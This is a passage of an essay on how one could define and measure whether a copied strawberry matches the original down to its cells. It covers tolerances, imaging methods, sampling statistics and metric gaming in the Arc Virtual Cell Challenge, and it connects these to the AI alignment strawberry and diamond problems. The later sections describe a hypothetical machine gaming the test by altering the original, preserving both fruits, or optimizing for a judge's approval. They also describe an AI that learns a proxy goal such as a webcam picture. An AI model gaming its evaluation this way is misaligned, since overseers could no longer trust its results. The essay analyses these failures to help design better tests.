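A criterion could demand an exact match in discrete features, such as the number of cells and the contact graph. Exact matching is transitive, and zero is a less arbitrary tolerance than 5 percent. Goodman took this approach to music in *Languages of Art* (1968). He argued that if a performance with one wrong note still counted as Beethoven's Fifth, a series of one-note errors could lead to "Three Blind Mice". He therefore required perfect compliance with the score, although this means a brilliant performance with one wrong note isn't a performance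 of the symphony.

A strawberry missing one of its 1.96 million cells would also fail an exact match. Features that change in whole steps can also depend on hidden cutoffs, because someone has to decide how small an area of contact still counts as touching and where one cell type ends and the next begins. In those cases, exact matching only moves the cutoff from the verdict to the definitions of the features.

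A natural gap in the data would make the exact cutoff unimportant. If deliberate copies had at most 0.5 percent of their cells out of place and ordinary siblings had at least 60 percent, we would classify every pair the same way with any cutoff between these figures. The rigid packings of mouse embryos have gaps of this kind, because no arrangement between two packings is stable. But no similar instability prevents someone from making a strawberry with 30 percent of its cells out of place, which would fall within the gap between copies and siblings.

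Reporting a score without a verdict removes the cutoff. If the laboratory reports volume, position and contacts separately, it doesn't need weights either, though it still has to choose the features. This is probably the best option for research, since readers can apply whatever cutoff suits their purpose. But the strawberry task has to end in success or failure, so somebody would have to turn the score into a verdict.

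The remaining option is to give a verdict only when it would be the same under every reasonable metric and cutoff. The easiest case is what Morreau calls dominance, where one candidate is at least as close as another in every respect, so the respects don't need to be weighed against each other.

Metrics can also agree on which copy is closer when neither copy dominates the other. For the six-cell row AAABBB, the charge for a wrong type determined whether the alternating or the stretched copy was closer. Another copy, AABABB, has its two middle cells swapped. Its distance from the original is at most 0.33 cell widths, the distance for moving those two cells back, and is lower if relabelling them adds less distance. The stretched copy's distance is 0.6, so the swapped copy is closer at every charge, even though two of its positions hold the wrong type and the stretched copy has all its types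 in the right order.

A copy passes only if it meets the strictest reasonable rule, and fails only if it doesn't meet even the most lenient one. The four sources of tolerance give some idea of the range. A copy that a good instrument can't distinguish from the original would probably pass under all four, and a copy that is less like the original than most siblings are like each other would probably fail under all four. Many copies in between would get no verdict.

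This approach depends on which metrics count as "reasonable". A metric built from features like "rolid" could reverse many comparisons, so someone has to exclude it, and it may be unclear exactly which metrics to exclude. But people who disagree about borderline metrics can still agree on many others. Goodman similarly concedes that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of how people perceive qualities such as colour and pitch, nearness on such a map has a good claim to be the standard measure of similarity. He adds that the laboratory creates this measure rather than discovering it, which would be no objection to a strawberry test.

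### When an arbitrary cutoff does harm

A cutoff is arbitrary if there is no good reason to prefer it to nearby ones, and harmful if using it leads to bad decisions. A speed limit of 70 is arbitrary, since 69 or 71 would do about as well, but it can still make a road safer. A cutoff can also be harmful despite having a good rationale. For example, the tolerance based on siblings comes from real measurements, but it would accept a copy that loses water twice as fast as the original.

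One way to check whether an arbitrary cutoff does harm is to move it and see which verdicts change. If 100 copies are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent wrong cells, moving the cutoff from 1 to 2 percent changes about ten verdicts. If every copy has either less than 0.5 percent or more than 5 percent wrong cells, the same move changes none.

When the choice of cutoff does change the verdict, the harm depends on how people use the verdict. A machine that makes a copy with 1.1 percent wrong cells is about as capable as one that makes a copy with 0.9 percent, so a judge who treats them very differently because of a 1 percent cutoff is making a mistake. Reporting the measured figure along with the verdict helps the judge avoid this. An arbitrary cutoff is more dangerous if the judge picks it after measuring the copy, because the judge can then defend 1.2 percent as easily as 1 percent and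 pass the copy with 1.1 percent. Writing down the cutoff before anyone makes the copy prevents this, even if the number is still arbitrary.

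## Could a written criterion be measured on a real strawberry?

A laboratory could write down the following complete criterion in advance and try to apply it to a 'Tristar' strawberry with 1.96 million cells, the average in Cheng and Breen's count. Like that count, it covers only the receptacle, without the cap and achenes. It counts the empty tubes that carry water as cells and excludes microbes. A copy must satisfy every clause. All the numbers are illustrative, and none has a firmer basis than the tolerances discussed earlier.

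| Clause | Illustrative limit | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Cell numbers differ by at most 0.1%, and so do the shares of skin, cortex, pith and vein cells, measured by the census distance | 1,960 cells too many or too few, and about 1,960 of the wrong type |
| Positions | After rotating and sliding, 99% of cells are within 20 micrometres of a counterpart of the same type | 19,600 misplaced cells |
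| Contacts | 99% of the contacts larger than 1,000 square micrometres in each fruit also exist in the other | About 137,000 missing contacts and as many extra ones |
| Volumes | 99% of cells are within 5% of their counterpart's volume | 19,600 cells of any size |
| Interior state | 99% of cells have their counterpart's ploidy, and the average mitochondrial volume in each patch of 100 neighbours is within 10% | 19,600 cells with the wrong ploidy, and any difference in protein counts or methylation |

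The figure for contacts assumes that each cell touches about 14 others, which is typical of closely packed cells. That gives 13.7 million contacts, though air gaps would lower the number.

These limits don't depend on where the errors are. 1,960 cells of the wrong type would be hard to notice if they were scattered through the fruit, but packed together they would fill a cube 2.3 millimetres wide. The 19,600 misplaced cells would fill one almost 5 millimetres wide. A stricter criterion could also limit the errors in each cubic millimetre, which holds about 167 cells.

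### Finding cells among particles

Every clause of the criterion relies on the word "cell", but cells aren't marked in a physical record of particles. A purely physical criterion would therefore need one rule for finding the cells and another for finding the edge of the fruit.

One candidate is the Alignment Research Center's proposed method for finding gliders, small patterns that travel across a simulated grid. In its example, scientists observe the grid only through two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent. The scientists train a model to predict the readings, then search the model for the reason this pattern is so common, which is that gliders travel from A to B. In a new case, they conclude that there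 was a glider if the same reason explains the readings, but not if the sensors fired 100 steps apart by coincidence.

A strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour go together. An object counts as a strawberry if these properties have their usual common cause. Under the suggested test, any argument that explains 99.9999 percent of the correlation must also apply to the object. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field passes. An atom-for-atom replica fails because its properties go together only as a result of machine copying. A fruit grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome also fails.

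For the strawberry task, this test has the same drawback as defining cell types by lineage, because a machine-made copy could never pass, however well its cells matched. Alignment Research Center thinks rejecting replicas is right for its own purpose, which includes telling real things from convincing fakes. The post says its approach could also define "identical down to the cellular level", but that this would be more complicated and less interesting, and it gives no definition.

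*Pointing to a Flower*, a forum post, asks how a program could keep track of one flower in a molecular simulation of a garden after someone outlines it. Following the original molecules fails because the flower replaces them. Following a connected region of high density fails if someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water. A more biological rule would include everything inside membranes that also contain the flower's DNA, and everything within a few micrometres of those membranes. According to the post, this rule can't separate clones, and it can no longer identify the flower if a laboratory swells the tissue for microscopy and the cells burst. Under this rule, two cloned strawberries that touched would count as one object, and a hollow in the middle of a strawberry would not count as part of it.

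The post proposes a rule based on information. X is everything inside a proposed boundary, Y is everything far away, and the summary f(X) contains whatever in X helps to predict Y. A boundary is good if shifting it slightly would make this summary longer. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary can be short, because little besides the flower's surface affects distant things. If the flower moves and the boundary stays behind, the flower becomes one of the distant things. Its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so their earlier positions predict their later ones, and the summary has to include the earlier position of every cell.

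This rule suits a cell-level criterion because it relies on structure that lasts while molecules come and go. However, the post says the rule is not yet formalized and suggests testing it first on something simpler, such as a wave. A commenter pointed out that a petal is an object too. The reply agreed that a petal would have a good boundary, and said that the outline drawn at the start determines which object the program follows. Similarly, a strawberry's cells, its veins and the whole fruit might all have good boundaries. The same rule could then find both the cells and the fruit, but someone would still have to choose the scale.

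A laboratory can avoid the general problem by using working definitions. For example, a cell could be any space at least 5 micrometres wide enclosed by a cell wall, and the fruit could end at the outer surface of the skin and at a flat cut just below the cap. These definitions rely on people or software to recognise a cell wall, so they aren't purely physical, but they would be enough for a test if the instruments can show the walls.

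### X-rays through a whole fruit

X-ray tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. It can already scan objects much larger than a strawberry. *Evolution of hierarchical phase-contrast tomography on the European Synchrotron beamlines* (Dejea, Brunet and colleagues, 2026) reports a 6.5-hour scan of a whole human brain with voxels about 15 micrometres wide. *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* presents a scan of another whole brain with voxels 7.72 micrometres wide. In *The Human Organ Atlas*, scans of whole organs have voxels about 20 micrometres wide, while scans of small regions inside intact organs have voxels as small as about 1 micrometre.

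A 'Tristar' strawberry is about 28 millimetres across, and its average cell is about 225 micrometres wide. With voxels of 7.72 micrometres, each cell would be about 29 voxels wide. The volume clause is still demanding, because a 5 percent difference in volume is only a 1.6 percent difference in width, or 3.7 micrometres. If software placed every wall half a voxel too far out, the volumes would be 11 percent too high, but this would have little effect on the comparison if the error were the same for both strawberries.

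A worse problem is that X-rays clearly show the boundary between a cell and an air space, but barely show the wall between two touching cells. *Automatic analysis of the 3-D microstructure of fruit parenchyma tissue* (Herremans, Verboven and colleagues, 2015) reports that between 34 and 42 percent of the average apple cell's surface faced air, depending on the variety, compared with 22 percent in 'Conference' pears. Software had to infer the rest of each outline. The team discarded cells that the software had separated badly, which left 500 to 1,500 per image. Those are enough to estimate an average, but the strawberry criterion also covers the cells that such a filter would discard.

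In *Automatic 3D cell segmentation of fruit parenchyma tissue from X-ray micro CT* (2024), Van Doorselaer, Verboven and Nicolai trained a neural network to fill in the missing walls. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for apple and 0.73 for pear, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for an older method. Pear was harder, partly because only 3 to 5 percent of its flesh was air, against 16 to 27 percent for apple. A network trained on one fruit did worse on the other, so strawberries would probably need their own training data. Each sample measured only 4 × 4 × 10 millimetres, about 1.4 percent of the volume of a 'Tristar' strawberry.

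Staining makes the cell walls easier to see. *Contrast-enhanced 3D micro-CT of plant tissues using different impregnation techniques* (Wang, Verboven and Nicolai, 2017) reports that soaking samples in caesium iodide increased the volume of cells that could be analysed by 85.4 percent in pear and 38.0 percent in tomato. But soaking a strawberry in caesium iodide would alter the original, which the machine was supposed to leave unchanged.

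*Spatial development of transport structures in apple (Malus × domestica Borkh.) fruit* reports that whole fruit can be scanned without preparation if no stain is used. The evidence on whether scanning harms the cells is mixed. *X-ray computed tomography in life sciences* reports that live cells survive scans at micrometre resolution. In *X‐ray micro‐CT imaging to study foliar water uptake mechanisms in plants*, living plants were scanned up to 14 times without visible damage. But *The pitfalls of in vivo imaging techniques* found leaking membranes and badly damaged RNA in plant stems after one to three scans.

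The doses may have differed, and the studies checked for damage in different ways. The 14-scan study relied mainly on inspecting the images, which wouldn't reveal broken RNA. A scan could therefore alter the insides of a strawberry's cells without changing their position or size. Finer detail also requires more radiation. Exposure rises roughly with the inverse cube of the width of the scanned region, so narrowing the region from 10 millimetres to 1 would multiply the exposure by about 1,000.

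The brain scans could not show whether tissue survives scanning, because the tissue was already dead. The brain that Dejea and colleagues scanned had been kept in formalin and then in 70 percent ethanol, a treatment that would also kill a strawberry's cells.

### Methods that use up the strawberry

The other main instruments show things that X-rays miss, but none leaves the fruit intact. The figures in the table are typical.

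| Method | Finest detail | Amount covered | Does the sample survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tomography | About 8 to 20 micrometres for a whole organ, 1 for a small region | A whole fruit | Perhaps, if unstained |
| Light-sheet microscopy of cleared tissue | One to several micrometres | Up to a few centimetres | No |
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres | About a cubic millimetre | No |
| Spatial transcriptomics | From single RNA molecules to spots 55 micrometres wide | Thin slices | No |
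| Single-cell sequencing | One cell, without its position | Thousands to millions of loose cells | No |

Light-sheet microscopy lights up one thin plane of a sample at a time. The laboratory first has to "clear" the tissue with chemicals that make it transparent, which kills the cells. Without clearing, Herremans and colleagues give a depth limit of less than 1 millimetre for confocal microscopy, another way of making three-dimensional images with light. In a strawberry, that depth is about four cells and covers the outer fifth of the flesh. Plants' waxy skins, cell walls and air pockets also hinder chemical treatment, according to *X-ray microscopy enables multiscale high-resolution 3D imaging of plant cells*.

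Electron microscopy shows walls and mitochondria clearly, so it could be used to check contacts and part of the interior. The difficulty is the amount of data it produces. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same rate, a 'Tristar' strawberry would need about 16 exabytes, or 16 million terabytes.

Spatial transcriptomics measures RNA in place on a thin slice of tissue. Single-cell sequencing, the method behind the strawberry leaf atlas, can measure many more genes, but only in cells that have been separated from the tissue. A ripe strawberry's flesh cells are too big for most droplet instruments, which take cells up to a few tens of micrometres wide, so a laboratory would probably have to sequence the cells' nuclei instead.

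Software then has to find the cells in the images, and it makes mistakes. In *A Digital Framework to Build, Visualize and Analyze a Gene Expression Atlas* (2014), Castro-González, Luengo-Oroz and colleagues mapped gene activity in zebrafish embryos. They checked their software's results against 689 hand-labelled nuclei and found an error rate of 4 percent, which they considered acceptable for their map. Newer software may do better, but 4 percent is 40 times the limit in the census clause.

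Errors of this size can have little effect on a census comparison if they are random and equally common in both strawberries. Suppose every cell is either cortex or pith, and the software mislabels 4 percent of each type. If one strawberry is a perfect copy of the other, the errors nearly cancel out, and the two censuses typically differ by about 0.02 percentage points. But in 7.7 percent of pairs of corresponding cells, or about 150,000 pairs, the two cells get different labels. The perfect copy would therefore pass the census clause but fail the position clause, which requires 99 percent of cells to have a counterpart of the same type.

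Alignment has to be accurate too. After the software aligned the embryos, Castro-González and colleagues still had to adjust them by hand, by an average of about one row of cells and 3 degrees. Some of this may have come from real differences between embryos, so a good copy should be easier to align. In a strawberry, though, a rotation error of 3 degrees would move cells near the skin by up to 0.7 millimetres. To keep them within 20 micrometres, the rotation must be accurate to within about 0.08 degrees.

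### Flat slices of solid tissue

Researchers usually slice tissue to see cell types in place, and a strawberry would be easier to measure if a few slices could represent the whole fruit. In *Beyond the Section Plane*, Ma, Edgren Schüllerqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how well slices represent a volume of tissue in human breast and lung tumours. They took 24 cylinders of tissue, each 2 millimetres wide, and stained 15 to 20 consecutive 4-micrometre slices from each. They then aligned the slices by computer, linked the pieces of each nucleus across slices, and compared the resulting volume with the separate slices.

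| Statistic | In three dimensions, compared with flat slices |
|---|---|
| Share of each cell type | Within 1.2 percentage points on average |
| Distance to the nearest cell of a given type | Always shorter, by a factor of up to 3.8 |
| Variety of cell types among neighbours | 13 to 19% higher |
| Contacts per cell | 1.6 to 4.0 times as many |

A flat slice doesn't show a cell's neighbours above and below it. Averaging more slices doesn't help, because every slice leaves them out. Simple geometry predicts a similar gap in plants. In closely packed tissue, each cell has about six neighbours on average in a flat cut, but about 14 in the solid tissue. A laboratory that checked the contact clause on separate slices would miss more than half the contacts.

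Ma and colleagues conclude that a single slice reliably measures the share of each cell type. It is reliable enough for tumour research, but a difference of 1.2 percentage points is 12 times what the census clause allows. Strawberries may also be harder to measure this way, because a slice is more likely to cut through a large cell than a small one. If pith cells were twice as wide as skin cells, a slice would cut through twice as large a share of them. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they can't recover the contacts between cells that the slice misses.

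Rebuilding a strawberry from slices would also be harder than rebuilding a piece of tumour. All the slices from one cylinder add up to 60 to 80 micrometres, about a third of the width of a strawberry cell. The software would have to follow a single strawberry cell through about 56 slices. The alignment was good, with half the errors below 1.79 micrometres, but the cell types were less consistent. Nuclei that appeared in two slices were assigned the same type in both 81.3 percent of the time, while those in five slices were assigned the same type in all five only 58.8 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues attributed the disagreement to linking errors, differences between batches or real variation in the markers.

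### Reading the original and keeping it

These instruments cannot measure every feature of the original without destroying it. An unstained X-ray scan can estimate the number, positions and volumes of the cells well, and their contacts more roughly. Measuring ploidy and mitochondrial volume requires methods that kill the cells.

Destroying the original only partly solves the problem, because the methods are hard to combine on the same tissue. Single-cell sequencing separates cells that must stay in place to test the contact clause, and the metal stains for electron microscopy interfere with reading RNA. A laboratory could divide the fruit between methods, but it would then measure most cells in only one way.

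Measuring the interior is harder for the machine than for the judge. The judge can wait until both strawberries are on the plate, scan them whole, and then slice them up. A machine that has to leave the original on the plate can't slice it up, so it must learn about the interior in some other way. It could take a small sample and infer the rest, or rely on measurements of other strawberries from the same plant. It could also destroy the original while measuring it and put two copies made from those measurements on the plate, but that would produce a matching pair, not a duplicate of a strawberry that still exists.

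Even a sample of 3,000 cells removes about 18 cubic millimetres of flesh. That is 0.15 percent of the strawberry's cells, more than the census clause allows the copy to be missing.

### What 3,000 cells can show

The judge doesn't have to examine every cell to check the census clause. Suppose the judge has maps of both strawberries, picks 3,000 cells of the original at random, and compares the type of each with that of its counterpart. If a fraction p of all pairs is mismatched, the chance of finding no mismatch is about

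(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the mismatch rate were 0.1 percent, a judge who checked 3,000 pairs of cells would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no mismatches. So if the judge finds none, the rate is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In a 'Tristar' strawberry, that means fewer than about 1,960 mismatched pairs. In general, when no mismatches are found, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of pairs checked.

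The same result covers the shares of cell types. Only mismatched pairs can make the two censuses differ, so the census distance can't be larger than the mismatch rate. (The total number of cells still needs a separate count.)

The test is so strict that a copy with a mismatch rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 pairs without a mismatch. To allow one mismatch and still show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the judge needs about 4,750 pairs. The labels also have to be almost perfect. With the 4 percent error rate from the example above, even a perfect copy would show about 230 false mismatches in 3,000 pairs.

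Loose cells are much less informative, because the judge can't match each cell to its counterpart and can only compare the share of each cell type. If 70 percent of the cells are cortex, two samples of 3,000 cells can easily differ by 2 percentage points by chance. Measuring the difference to within 0.1 points would take about 885,000 cells from each strawberry.

Sampling works for a census because each cell adds to the total regardless of where it is. It works poorly for arrangement because a contact involves two cells, and a random sample rarely includes both. With 3,000 cells out of 1.96 million, only about 32 of the 13.7 million contacts would have both of their cells in the sample. A sample with no mismatches also can't rule out 1,960 mismatches elsewhere, or show whether they would be spread through the flesh or all in one vein.

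The judge could instead sample small blocks, each made up of one cell and its 14 or so neighbours. The same 3,000 cells make 200 blocks. If every block matches, the judge can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 percent of such blocks contain an error, which is a much weaker result than 0.1 percent. Scattered blocks also can't show whether a vein runs unbroken from the pith to an achene, so the judge has to follow the whole vein to check that.

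## What happens when the measure becomes a target?

In the three strawberry cultivars Cheng and Breen studied, heavier fruit had more cells, so a judge comparing two ordinary strawberries can use weight as a rough guide to cell number. But a machine that has to match a strawberry's weight could inject a smaller fruit with water, and the judge could then no longer infer cell number from weight.

When cells match in type, position and volume, their walls and sap will often match too, because the same growth process produced them all. A machine that only has to pass a test doesn't have to preserve these links, and a more capable machine can find more ways to get the measured features right and the rest wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

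### Predicting how cells respond

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a cell biology contest that the Arc Institute in California first ran in 2025, shows how this can happen. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. They had to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond to a knockdown, which turns down the activity of one gene. The institute had measured the RNA of about 300,000 cells, covering 300 knockdowns. It gave the teams the data for 150 knockdowns, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final test.

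The contest used three measures, which Hugging Face's *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025) explains for newcomers:

- Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and measured activity of a gene, taken over about 18,000 genes.
- The differential expression score is the share of the genes that really changed that the prediction also picks out. If a prediction picks out too many genes, the scoring program keeps only the strongest candidates, up to the true number.
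- The perturbation discrimination score checks whether the predicted effect of a knockdown is closer to that knockdown's real effect than to the real effects of the others. If r of the T knockdowns are closer than the right one, the score is 1 − r/T. Guessing gives about 0.5.

The discrimination score was worth including because it exposes models that can't distinguish one knockdown from another. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that most knockdowns change few genes, so a model can get a small error by predicting the same average every time.

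Arc scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged the three. On each measure, a perfect prediction scored 1, and one that matched the baseline or did worse, by any amount, scored 0. The baseline was the average effect of the training knockdowns.

### Bigger errors, better scores

The discrimination score measures distance by summing the differences over all genes. Suppose there are only two genes, and that knockdown A raises gene 1 by 3 units and leaves gene 2 unchanged, while knockdown B changes neither. A team predicts that A will raise gene 1 by 1 unit and gene 2 by 2.

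| Prediction for A | Distance from A's real effect | Distance from B's real effect | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 up by 1, gene 2 up by 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | B |
| The same, multiplied by 10 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 10 + 20 = 30 | A |

The first prediction has the right total amount of change but is closer to the wrong knockdown. Multiplying it by 10 makes the error almost seven times as large, but the prediction is then closer to A than to the wrong knockdown, so the discrimination score rises.

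Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found the same effect in real data. They used the effects of 115 knockdowns in another human cell line as predictions for the same knockdowns in the stem cells. These predictions scored barely above 0.5 with the contest's distance, but close to 0.8 with a distance that compares only the direction of the changes. Giving each prediction the right total size left the contest's score near 0.5, but multiplying all the predictions by a large number raised it sharply.

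A knockdown with a weak effect is fairly close to any modest prediction, so it often ranks above the correct knockdown. When predictions are very large, every real effect is far from them, and the ranking depends mostly on whether the genes with large real changes move in the predicted direction.

Liu and colleagues deny that this is an artefact of "hacking" the score. They argue that the direction of a knockdown's effect is more reproducible than its size, since two common ways of processing the same data gave similar directions but very different sizes. They were also contestants, and their third-placed method included a scaling step chosen to improve the discrimination score. Their argument is fair if the aim is to learn whether each gene's expression rises or falls. But Arc wanted to know whether a model could replace an experiment, which a model couldn't do if it made every change ten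 times too large.

### The error that stopped counting

Mean absolute error should have penalised these inflated predictions. However, almost every model did worse than the baseline on it and so scored 0, and a larger error could not lower that score any further.

Lapierre reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor at 0, an error 37 times the baseline's would score 1 − 37 = −36. Even with perfect results on the other two measures, the average would be about −11, compared with 0.67 with the floor. Lapierre calculates that all of the top 50 entries would have had negative scores without the floor.

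The organisers had chosen the floor deliberately. *virtual cell challenge*, by lcmchris, quotes their explanation that a model might do badly on one measure and still do well on others. The floor is reasonable for a contest meant to encourage different approaches, but it let teams abandon a measure.

The scaling also gave unusual weight to gains in the discrimination score. The baseline scored 0.514 on discrimination and 0.106 on differential expression. A gain of 0.1 therefore closed about 21 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for discrimination, but only 11 percent for differential expression. The second-placed team noticed this and designed its method around it.

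### Points from transformed data

Some teams reportedly raised their scores without improving their predictions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes contestants who multiplied their scores by transforming their data, and reports that random data transformed this way sometimes beat the top models.

Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* explains how mixing raw counts with logarithms could raise the differential expression score. Teams submitted their predicted cells along with untreated "control" cells for comparison. Some submitted the controls as raw counts and the predictions as logarithms. A count of 100 then became about 4.6 while a count of 1 became about 0.7, so the most active genes seemed to change most. The scoring program kept those genes, and many were correct because active genes were often on the true list of changed genes, whichever gene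 had been turned down. Some were on it for about 100 of the 150 training knockdowns.

Arc added a check for mismatched data, but Chu found a way around it. Chu set the control cells to almost zero and gave every predicted cell the same ordinary average. In a test on the training data, this scored 0.32 for differential expression, about three times the baseline, although the predictions contained no information about any particular knockdown. Chu thought of it too late to try it on the leaderboard.

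For comparison, Lapierre split the real cells from each knockdown in half and scored one half against the other. The score was only about 0.39, so repeating the actual experiment would have scored little better than Chu's trick. Lapierre traced the problem partly to barely active genes that random noise had put on the true list.

### From three measures to six

During the contest, Arc added a separate Generalist Prize, for which it ranked 50 leading entries on each of seven measures and averaged the ranks. This favoured a more accurate model. *PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by members of the winning team from Altos Labs, reports an error of 0.086 for the best version of their model, against 0.231, 0.770 and 6.723 for three other leading generalist entries.

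The entry with an error of 6.723 did well because ranks also limit the penalty for a bad result. An entry that comes last on one measure loses the same number of places whether its error is twice the winner's or 78 times. The entry came from Turbine, a company that models cells, whose *How did we get a regression model to the top* reports that Arc's version of one of the added measures gave unexpectedly favorable scores to predictions of averages, the kind Turbine had made.

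Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) concludes that a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". For the second contest, Arc moved to six measures. It also made the task harder by asking for predictions in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test, without releasing any examples of how those cells respond to knockdowns.

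The gene-sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced in November that it had beaten about 1,500 competitors to win the Arc virtual cell competition, using data from its own large collection of knockdown experiments. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives Illumina's score as 0.4399 and says that all of the top seven used real experiments. The rules allowed teams to train on any data. The score can't be compared with those from 2025 because both the task and the measures changed. It also doesn't show how much harder the new measures were to exploit.

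Turbine defends the original measures as "a reasonable first attempt" and says they were less flawed than critics claimed. Each captured a different aspect of a prediction, and no single practical use could determine which mattered most. Arc points out that knowing the scoring system wasn't enough to win, since teams still needed real biological information to do well on differential expression. The measures themselves seem defensible. Much of the trouble came from two choices about how to use them, the floor at 0 and letting teams supply their own controls.

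Adding measures doesn't settle which model is best, either. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found that different measures ranked them in markedly different orders. Turbine advises testing a model on the task people want it for, such as predicting whether cells survive a treatment.

### Passing the test with a bad copy

The illustrative strawberry criterion avoids the contest's floor, because a copy has to satisfy every clause. A machine could still look for other shortcuts.

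One way to game the measure is to alter the original. Chu's trick worked by changing the control cells, and a machine could likewise alter the strawberry it was supposed to copy. If veins were hard to build, for instance, it could destroy the original's veins and make a copy without any. To prevent this, the criterion should require the judge to compare the copy with a record of the original, made at a fixed time before the machine gets access to it. It should also require that the original still match that record at the end, apart from the changes expected in a picked fruit.

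An X-ray scan could provide most of the record. To check the cells' interiors, the judge could remove a small sample of flesh before the scan and later see whether the remaining cells resemble it on average. This would reveal a change throughout the fruit, but probably not a change in a few cells.

A machine could also freeze both strawberries or fix them in formalin, a preservative. Neither fruit would then ripen or rot, so they would pass almost any test of whether they behave alike over the next few days. A clause requiring both strawberries to be alive and at room temperature until the judge has finished observing them would prevent this. The judge could check that they take up oxygen and lose water at normal rates, then freeze or fix them to examine their cells.

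The hardest shortcut to block is matching only the measured features. A copy could have the right cells in the right places but contain a poison, or have walls twice as firm as the original's. The judge could add a clause for each of these, but the machine could still pass with a copy that differs in a feature nobody had thought of.

A better clause would let the judge test extra features without announcing which. Before the machine started, the judge would write a long list of cell-level features with tolerances and seal it. Once the copy was finished, the judge would test a random selection from the list. If the list had 200 features and the copy was wrong on 20 of them, testing 20 at random would catch at least one error about 89 percent of the time. Features missing from the list would still go untested.

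The discrimination score can also be gamed if a laboratory accepts any copy that is closer to the original than to the original's siblings. Suppose the original's pith cells are 10 percent larger than average and its siblings' are average. A copy whose pith cells are 30 percent larger than average is 20 points from the original and 30 from the siblings, so it would pass even though it exaggerates the original's peculiarities. A fixed tolerance on each feature prevents this, so a comparison with siblings should never be enough on its own for a pass.

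### Strawberries and diamonds

These clauses help a judge recognise a bad copy, but getting a machine to aim for a good one is a different problem. Yudkowsky's early example of asking for a real strawberry, not a plastic one, is a simpler version of that problem. He leaves out side effects, such as mugging somebody for the strawberry, and philosophical doubts about what counts as a strawberry. He assumes that people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is, as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. The remaining problem is how to convey that idea to the AI.

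If we taught an AI what a strawberry is by showing it strawberries through a webcam, every example would fit both "strawberry" and "whatever makes the webcam show this picture". An AI that learned the second idea might accept a photograph as a strawberry.

Conveying "identical at the cellular level" to the AI is even harder, because nobody has two such strawberries to show it. The closest substitute would be two scans of one strawberry taken a few minutes apart, with scans of sibling strawberries as negative examples. Even then, the AI might learn that strawberries are identical only if they are the same object.

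Soares compares the strawberry task with making as much diamond as possible, and says "diamond" is a significantly simpler concept than "strawberry" and "cellularly identical". Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice, so each atom inside it has four carbon neighbours. A program could check this one atom at a time, without an original to compare with or a list of cell types. A few cases would be doubtful, such as surface atoms and impurities, but far fewer than in a strawberry.

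Soares wrote in 2022 that we have basically no idea how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue diamond. He expected that an AI trained to make diamond-like things would do something else once it became capable enough. If he is right, defining cell-level identity as clearly as diamond would still leave the main difficulty unsolved.

### Precise rules or good judgement?

Since every written clause can have a loophole, a loose criterion and a sensible judge may be better. A judge can see that a strawberry pickled in formalin is a poor result without a clause about formalin. A judge can also respond to a trick that nobody foresaw, whereas Arc's check stopped one kind of mismatched data but missed Chu's variant.

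But good judgement doesn't work well on details that people can't see. Chu points out that we have no intuition for what a list of 18,000 gene activities should look like, and we have none for the positions of two million cells either. A judge without precise measurements would have to rely on outward appearance, which a good wax model could match. Judges can also disagree, or change their standards after seeing the result. And if the machine has information about who the judge is, it can optimize for that person's approval instead of for a good copy.

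A rough measure is usually enough for a laboratory that only wants to describe how similar two ordinary strawberries are, since nothing is trying to exploit it. For the strawberry task, it would be better for the judge to write a precise criterion in advance and keep its limits sealed, while the machine gets the plain request to copy the strawberry down to its cells. If the machine were told that 1 percent of cells could be out of place, it could save effort by leaving the hardest 1 percent wrong. Without that number, its safest course is to get as many right as it can. To be fair to the machine, the request should still say what doesn't count, such as microbes and exact protein counts.

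The judge should also be able to reject a copy that meets the written criterion, but not accept one that fails it. The judge could then act on an unforeseen trick, and the machine would gain nothing by persuading the judge to overlook a failed measurement. The judge might sometimes reject a good copy, so the rules should require a written reason for any rejection that others can check.

This arrangement also fits Soares's task, which is partly meant to test whether people can direct a capable AI. Suppose a machine makes a good copy only after its users block every shortcut they can think of. The users have learned that it can copy strawberries, but they have little reason to trust it with a request whose loopholes they haven't found.
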